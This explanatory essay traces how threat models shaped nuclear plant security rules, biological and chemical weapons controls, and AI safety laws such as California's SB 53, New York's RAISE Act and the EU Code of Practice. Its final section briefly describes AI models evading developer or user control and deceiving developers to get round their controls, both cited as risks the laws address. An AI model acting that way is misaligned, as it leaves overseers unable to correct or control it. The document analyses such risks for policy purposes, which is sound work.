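The staff had very little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants, so they had to extrapolate. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number, reasoning that a bigger group would be easier to detect before it struck and that several cells working together, as on 11 September, would not necessarily all choose the same plant. Intelligence officials had no information that contradicted these judgements, but stressed how uncertain the judgements were.

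### What changed after the industry objected

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the companies, state governments and other federal agencies, and asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and at what cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, replied in detail.

| Feature | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
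|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | A smaller bomb, of the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shields obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million a site, and up to $2 million a year | Several removed, others kept | Two more removed |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but sites could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

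The commissioners accepted the staff's number of attackers but reduced the weight of equipment that each could carry.

NRC officials told the auditors that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of how reasonable the defences would be. This explanation is partly plausible, since terrorists had seldom used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and the staff kept the insider threat despite the cost. The auditors criticised the procedure but did not claim that the industry had dictated the list. The same people had assessed the threat and collected the industry's objections at the same time, so nobody outside could tell which reasons had prevailed. The NRC said it had combined the two tasks to save time after the attacks.

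The evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed was strong. Police or other officials had found one of them in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain. The decision document gave no reason for leaving them out. In their written votes and interviews, the commissioners applied different tests. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, so defending against them was the government's job. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face them. A third would have included both, and told the auditors that defending against one of them was affordable.

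A comparison with the Department of Energy suggests that more than intelligence shaped the NRC's decision. The department guards its own nuclear sites, some of which face the same danger of sabotage as power plants. It used similar intelligence and the same method to set the number of attackers, but its list for those sites included weapons that the NRC's did not. The department also has a stricter list for sites with nuclear weapons, where a theft could have far worse consequences.

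The auditors recommended that a separate office deal with the industry, and that the commissioners write down what made a threat unreasonable for private guards to defend against. In a letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) said it had already made the first change. It rejected the second because detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' legal authority to decide. Discretion has some value when attackers change their methods faster than officials can amend criteria. But the auditors had asked for a statement of which factors counted and how much, and the commissioners could have revised it as threats changed.

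In 2007 the NRC put the new requirements into a general regulation that required plants to prepare for attackers coming in several teams from several directions. It again left out aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had petitioned for barriers of steel beams and cables around the plants. The NRC refused, arguing that the armed forces and other agencies were responsible for stopping aircraft and that plants already had to limit the damage from a crash.

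### Twenty sites out of 65

The NRC tests plants by sending in mock attackers, who try to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. Their numbers and weapons match those on the list. By 1 November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the country's 65 sites under the new rules. It said most plants performed well, but the auditors thought it was too early to conclude that every site could defend itself.

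At one site auditors observed, mock attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already shot them. In two of the exercises, guards left positions covering a gap in the fence once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat included, even though a real group could have been larger. The owner spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and the site passed a second test.

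The tests also gave the defenders advantages they would not have in a real attack. Sites knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attack usually began soon after the agreed period opened. Holt and Andrews add that Wackenhut, which supplied the mock attackers, also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

### The proposal of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and make its security rules "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC's resulting proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), keeps the design basis threat as the attack that reactors must withstand, but changes what counts as withstanding it.

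Guards must now prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would let owners choose a different standard, under which guards would have to prevent a release of radiation above a dose limit taken from the safety rules. For most reactors the limit is 25 rem at the site boundary, which regulators adopted in the 1960s. An owner who chose the new standard would look for "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that the listed attackers could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the limit. If a reactor had none, even assuming that neither guards nor operators intervened, most of the physical security rules would no longer apply to it.

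The proposal also drops the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. An owner could rely entirely on the police with the commission's prior approval. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. Owners of some separate stores of spent fuel could choose rules that do not require protection against the design basis threat.

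In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. Some of the examples support him. Modern sensors can detect an intruder without the prescribed lighting, and a rule written for large water-cooled reactors may make little sense for a small one whose fuel cannot melt in the same way. The NRC expects existing reactors to meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage. It estimates that the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, almost all of it for the industry.

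The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) presents the case against the proposal. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, calls the proposal a way to save owners money. He argues that police have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. He also objects that the proposal would allow a release worse than Three Mile Island's. He is right about the limit, since 25 rem is at least 250 times the dose the NRC thought possible at that plant's boundary. How often the limit would matter depends on how many owners choose the new standard and whether inspectors accept their calculations. Lyman welcomed one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection for a more highly enriched fuel many new reactor designs need.

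The rule was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. The NRC had extended the public comment period past its original end date of 27 July. In February it had planned to publish the final rule on 23 November, the deadline set by the president's order, but a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), updated in May, listed 11 January 2027. In late October, the NRC described a different rule as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

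### Can officials judge danger and cost separately?

Every design basis depends on how likely and how bad an event would be, and on how much someone should pay to prevent it. Regulators can't avoid the judgement about cost, because a plant that had to withstand everything would never open. Stating the two judgements separately shows which one decided the outcome. If the commissioners had written that a weapon was likely but too expensive to defend against, rather than unlikely, Congress would have had a reason to pay for the defence or give the job to the police.

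The separation is easiest for accidents, because analysts can estimate how often they happen. In 1986 the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. The public can debate that goal and leave disputes over a given plant's estimated risk to engineers.

There is no comparable frequency for attacks, but the break-even method can still be used to work out how much added risk the savings would justify. The NRC estimates that its 2026 proposal would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. If a successful attack did damage on that scale, the savings would be worthwhile only if weaker security raised the yearly chance of such an attack, across all American plants, by less than about one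 in 4,000. Nobody can measure a change that small in the behaviour of terrorists. Supporters of the proposal have to believe that the increase would be below that threshold, and they can reasonably argue that some of the rules they want to drop never reduced the danger.

Formally separating threat assessment from decisions about paying for protection is not enough if the same people do both. TEPCO's managers had an estimate of the wave's height, but they would also have had to pay for the breakwater, and they responded by questioning the estimate. An outside reviewer could avoid that conflict of interest, though secrecy limits who can review a list of potential attackers. The NRC has an independent committee of safety experts, but according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published that November states that the committee's reviews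 do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks.

Even honest procedures will not fully separate assessing threats from deciding which ones a plant must withstand. The staff who screened weapons in 2003 had to decide which ones belonged to armies, which was partly a decision about whose job it was to defend against them. They also had to limit how many attacks they considered, since the list of possible attacks is endless.

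Regulators can limit the damage from threats that plants are not required to withstand by making operators prepare for the effects. After 11 September the NRC ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, using equipment they already had or could easily obtain, though it did not require them to withstand an airliner. Portable pumps and spare sources of power are useful whether an aircraft, a bomb or a flood has destroyed the normal ones. The Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima found that Japan's regulator had learned of this requirement years before the tsunami and had not passed it on to the plants.

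## How have threat models shaped the control of biology and chemistry?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and check it against records, so a missing can shows up in the accounts. This works poorly for germs, because a microbiologist can take a few bacteria and grow billions more while the original stock stays in the freezer. Many dangerous chemicals are also raw materials for ordinary products. Officials who write rules for biology and chemistry therefore rely heavily on guesses about who might cause harm, and the rules differ greatly depending on whether the officials had in mind a clumsy scientist, a hostile government or a murderer.

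### Accidents in the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. He and other scientists then called for an international moratorium, as Russo recalls in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

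The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that scientists match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Ordinary laboratory practice would be enough for the safest work, while riskier work would require sealed equipment and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

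The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment. For many experiments they also had to use a weakened strain, of which no more than one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling that much could leave about ten survivors. Spilling ten litres could leave 100,000, which helps explain why the guidelines restricted large batches. A weakened strain stays weak even if a worker forgets to seal a cabinet, so these two barriers are less likely to fail together than two that depend on the same workers.

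The guidelines relied on scientists to obey them. A committee at each university reviewed planned experiments, and NIH could withdraw its grants from institutions that broke the rules. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most did. This arrangement was reasonable for people who did not want to infect themselves or their neighbours, but it would have done little to stop anyone who wanted to cause an outbreak.

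Experiments soon lowered estimates of the risk. British researchers fed volunteers K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out in their guts within days. Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist who had wanted strict rules, spent years building a weakened version of K-12 and concluded that even the ordinary strain was very hard to make dangerous. In 1977 he told NIH he had changed his mind. To test something close to the original fear, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH then put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected, and the team reported in 1979 that the virus itself was far more infectious than bacteria carrying its DNA.

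In 1977 biologists found that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria that receive raw animal DNA will rarely make a working animal protein. This also suggested that the risk was lower than feared. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years. The tests justified this for accidents with a weak strain, which the guidelines mainly covered, but they provided no evidence about the risk from someone who deliberately chose a hardier microbe.

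The guidelines also applied only to work with altered or synthetic genetic material, so they did not cover a laboratory handling a dangerous natural microbe. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards and removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the draft would cover natural agents that cause human disease and require institutions to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment. The comment period closed on 19 October.

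### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, came into force a month after Asilomar. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspection body. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

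Britain had wanted a way to investigate complaints, but Moscow refused to let foreign inspectors into the country. American officials accepted the treaty anyway. President Nixon had already given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons were unreliable in battle and nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. If a country would gain little by cheating, checking for violations hardly seemed worth a long dispute with Moscow.

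The Soviet leadership judged the weapons differently. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which did weapons research under cover of a civilian drug industry. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It also had access to the new genetics, and Soviet scientists attended Asilomar.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect it. Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, who went to the city in 1992 to investigate. His team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that year that the military had been responsible.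 Western governments had already learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989.

Inspectors might struggle to find a biological weapons program because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small plant looks like any other laboratory. UN inspectors could search anywhere in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but they needed four years to get it to admit making biological weapons. Their best evidence was that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use.

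Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The objection is a serious one, since weak inspections that find nothing can give false reassurance. But suspicions about the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk went unresolved for 13 years, and even a limited right to visit would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming tainted meat.

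### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died. Many officials suspected foreign terrorists or Iraq. Genetic tests then showed that the spores belonged to a strain widely used in American biodefence research.

The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the 2001 anthrax letters and later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In August 2008 it named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had killed himself the week before, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

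The spores in the letters contained an unusual mixture of genetic variants. The FBI compared them with more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and traced every full match to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found these results consistent with an origin in the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, partly because the same variants might have arisen in another batch. More than 100 people also had access to the flask or its contents, so the FBI relied on other evidence to single out Ivins, such as his unexplained late hours in the laboratory before the letters were posted. The evidence makes him a plausible culprit, though many colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion.

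If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a disloyal employee, and most of the barriers around his laboratory could not stop him. Congress responded to the attacks in 2002 by requiring everyone who held certain dangerous agents to register and pass an FBI check. From 2012, laboratories also had to assess the suitability of staff who worked with the most dangerous agents.

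At the same time, the government funded far more research on these agents. NIH's biodefence spending rose from around $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year within a few years. By 2008, about 400 facilities and 15,000 people were approved to handle the listed agents. This expansion was a response to the anthrax letters, but it also increased the number of people with access to such agents. According to the FBI, the attacker had come from this group.

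If screening leaves one authorised person in 100,000 who would attack in a given year, 5,000 authorised people would mean an attack every 20 years on average. With 15,000 people, there would be one about every seven years, unless screening also became three times as good. These rates are invented, and one disputed case is not enough to estimate real ones. The research also produced vaccines and treatments that would help in a natural outbreak or an attack by anyone.

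Accidents are better documented. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, may have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax, though none fell ill. Weeks later, workers at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Congress's auditors had warned in 2007 that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories the country had or what their combined risk was.

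### Lists and purposes

In 1995, a man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail, and prosecutors found that possessing them was not in itself a federal crime. The next year, the US Congress told health officials to list dangerous "select agents" and regulate their transfer. With a list, honest scientists know exactly what they must report and inspectors know what to look for, but the list doesn't cover a new or altered microbe until officials add it.

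The Fink report, published in 2004 by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, called for review of seven kinds of experiment because of their likely results. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or make a microbe resist treatment, spread more easily, infect new hosts, escape detection, cause worse disease or become easier to use as a weapon. Such descriptions could cover a microbe that was not on any list, but someone had to predict what an experiment would produce.

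The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, combines a list with a rule about purpose. Its three schedules list the chemicals that plants must declare and inspectors check most closely. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine appears in no schedule because industry needs it in huge amounts. Investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped it on towns, and this use breached the treaty even though chlorine is unscheduled.

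| Basis of control | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named items | US select agents; chemical schedules | Officials must know of a danger before they can list it |
| Expected results | The Fink report's seven experiments | Reviewers must predict how an experiment will turn out |
| Purpose | General purpose criterion; Biological Weapons Convention | Inspectors must work out what the owner intends |

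The Novichok nerve agents tested this combination. Soviet chemists developed them in secret, and Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, disclosed their existence in 1992, as negotiators were finishing the treaty. The treaty's schedules did not list them. Mirzayanov published formulas in 2008, but governments remained reluctant to discuss them, partly because listing a poison also draws attention to it.

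In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison that summer died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack broke the treaty, because the purpose rule covered the poison even though it was not on any schedule. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, the first change to those lists. Nine months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, found that he had been exposed to a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not itself listed.

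The purpose rule therefore gave grounds for condemning both attacks, but inspectors could not have used it to decide which factory to visit beforehand. The schedules can help them decide only for declared plants and known chemicals. Listing the Novichoks was worthwhile because it obliged states to declare them, but a government chemist could make an agent outside the new entries within a year.

New developments in biology make control lists even harder to apply. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) discusses cells that scientists assemble from molecular parts, which may not fit rules based on named organisms or DNA sequences. It recommends that officials consider a cell's properties, intended use and setting.

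### An attacker who chooses

The anthrax letters also led the government to compare biological threats so it could decide what to spend on vaccines, drugs and detectors. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 agents using a long event tree, the method Norman Rasmussen's team had used for reactors. Experts estimated probabilities for steps such as terrorists' choice of agent and method of release.

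The National Academies' 2008 review objected that terrorists, unlike machines, react to defences. If hospitals stock a treatment for one agent, attackers may choose another. The review recommended that DHS model attackers as choosing whatever best serves their aims given the defences in place. It also found DHS's method too complicated and urged the department not to base decisions on the method's results until it had corrected the faults.

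An invented example shows how much the objection can matter. Experts think terrorists have a 60 per cent chance of choosing agent A, 30 per cent of B and 10 per cent of C. An attack would kill 100 people with A, 60 with B and 50 with C. The government can afford either a vaccine that cuts deaths from A to 20, or extra hospital capacity that cuts deaths from every agent by 45 per cent.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the probabilities stay fixed | Deaths if attackers choose the deadliest agent |
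|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 |
| Vaccine against A | 35 | 60 |
| Hospital capacity | 45.65 | 55 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks better. If attackers respond, they switch to B after the vaccine arrives, and hospital capacity saves more lives.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the original approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that event trees remained useful alongside models of a thinking opponent, and that probabilities could express what defenders believed about attackers' choices. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox replied in 2011 that attackers know things defenders don't and may learn from the defenders' analysis.

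The opposite assumption, that terrorists always find the deadliest option, can also mislead. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A better model would let attackers choose only among methods they could plausibly carry out. Such a model needs evidence about attackers' abilities, which is scarce, but it still accounts for the chance that a defence will shift the attack elsewhere.

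### Dangerous research

Unlike Aum's members, who wanted to kill people, the scientists at the centre of the dispute over "gain-of-function" research want to prevent disease but might cause it. Gain of function means a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* dates the political argument to 2011, when two NIH-funded teams altered a bird flu virus to learn whether it could adapt to spread between mammals. Supporters thought the answer would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Opponents feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy the published method.

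The government responded with a series of review policies and, from 2014 to 2017, a pause in funding for some experiments. The Covid-19 pandemic made the argument fiercer, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and write a replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one.

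The replacement came out in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), who welcomes the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven already appeared in the Fink report. One addition is the recreation of an extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus. The policy covers any harmful microbe or toxin, and its drafters describe it as a shift from relying on lists to judging risk.

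Researchers must now certify in writing whether a project could produce one of these results. If it could, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits and plans changes to the experiment that would prevent the result. A single independent body then advises the funding agency and may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that declare a project harmless. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report a banned result can lose federal life sciences research funding for up to five years.

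Removing the list means a scientist can no longer escape review by using a microbe that no official has named. It also makes it harder to tell which projects need review. A project needs review if experts would expect a banned result with "a non-trivial likelihood", and reviewers must also weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it aims to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both comments appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

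Agencies had suspended 40 projects under the 2025 order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This supports the complaint that the rules catch work that has little to do with the pandemics they are meant to prevent. A researcher who faces a five-year penalty for guessing wrong about what the rules cover has good reason to avoid the whole area, including studies that would help in an outbreak. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria, which could make researchers less wary. The agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

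The funding ban also doesn't cover privately funded work, which its drafters acknowledge would take a new law to stop. Purely computational research remains legal in most cases, though the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology with AI. Experts still dispute how much AI helps novices in the laboratory. The policy separately bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which guards against foreign governments more than against accidents.

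### A warning before the organism exists

A footnote to the list of banned results includes the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might spread almost unchecked. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that limit bacteria, mostly recognise molecules by their shape. A mirror bacterium might escape them all and infect people, animals and plants. Most antibiotics would also fail, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The scientists published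 a 299-page technical report with the article. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

A ban on mirror life would meet some of the conditions for a good rule unusually well. It would sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without a living organism. Few laboratories could attempt the work, and it would need large investments. WHO says the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it at 10 to 30 years. A ban would be harder to agree on once companies and careers depended on the research.

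The weak point is the first condition, that a path to the harm exists. Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would find enough food outside the laboratory, since it could not digest many natural nutrients. After Asilomar, researchers could test their fears on a weakened strain in a sealed room. For mirror life, the decisive test would be to build the organism. The 2024 group opposes that even with engineered safeguards, and the burden of proof now falls on anyone who wants to proceed. The group has invited other scientists to challenge its analysis, and laboratories can still test how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules.

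Officials also have to choose the stage at which to stop the work. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, distinguishes individual mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce. A rule that applied only to the finished organism would take effect very late, so some scientists would forbid an earlier step, making a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would be a major step towards a mirror cell. That makes it a natural point for control, but it would also be useful for making drugs, so banning it would give up more useful research than banning only the organism.

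International bodies have so far issued advice on mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines. The board warns that progress could make creating mirror life cheaper and possible for more people. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, has convened an international group to recommend ways of preventing mirror life. The group's four co-chairs come from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China (Carnegie, *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). At a meeting in Geneva, the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

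The American funding ban goes further than any of this, but it does not bind privately funded laboratories or other governments. 虎嗅网 reports that no country has passed a law against creating mirror life, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage.

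## Which threats are AI laws and company policies built around?

Unlike mirror bacteria, advanced AI systems already exist. By the autumn of 2026, three American states and the European Union had written rules for the companies that build them, and many of these companies also publish safety policies. These rules and policies depend on threat models because most of the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have never happened. Few of them describe a threat model in full, but readers can infer each one's threat model from its definitions and warning signs.

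### One definition in three states

California enacted Senate Bill (SB) 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws use the term "catastrophic risk". As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, the Californian definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

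1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Each item implies a different threat model. In the first, a person wants to kill and the model provides the skill they lack. In the second, the model commits the harmful act, though a person may have set it going. The third is loss of control, regardless of anyone's intent.

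New York's original act had its own standard, "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses California's definition instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

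None of the three laws lists the abilities that make a model dangerous. Instead, large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they define dangerous abilities and what they do about them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required by California and New York identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework.

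### What the definition leaves out

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". If a model stole $2,000 from each of a million people, $2 billion in total, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that the thefts were one incident. Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not qualify, although one attack that seriously injured 51 people would.

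Slower harms, such as mass unemployment, emotional dependence on chatbots and the gradual spread of false beliefs, are even further outside the definition because they don't arise from one incident or from any of the three kinds of conduct. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination and consumer deception. Legislators had a reason to keep these subjects apart, since incident reports are a poor way to detect harms that don't happen on a particular date.

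The definition also misses some sudden disasters. If a model running a chemical plant killed 60 people by mistake, the accident would not count, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded control. If a hacker used a model to black out a city but supervised every step, the attack would fall outside the second item because it had human oversight.

The laws treat theft of a model inconsistently. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Frameworks must describe how the company protects its weights, but a theft becomes a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Before then, other states could have been looking for the stolen copy. By contrast, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round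 its controls even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Europe's four risks

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market. The effect could come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act doesn't specify a number of deaths or amount of damage.

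Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include damage to public mental health and democratic processes, and harm from concentrated power, so it covers some of the slow harms that the American laws omit. But each company judges whether such a risk is serious enough to act on.

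| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No figure |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for theft of weights |
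| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit in Illinois; elsewhere the company describes its use of outside assessors | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, starts the audits in 2028 and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, so the company still chooses the threat model that the auditor uses.

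The Code is the only one of these rules to require risk modelling by name. Measure 3.3 tells signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on what qualifies. Fault trees and event trees worked for reactors because engineers could list most of the ways a known machine might fail. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses, and its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

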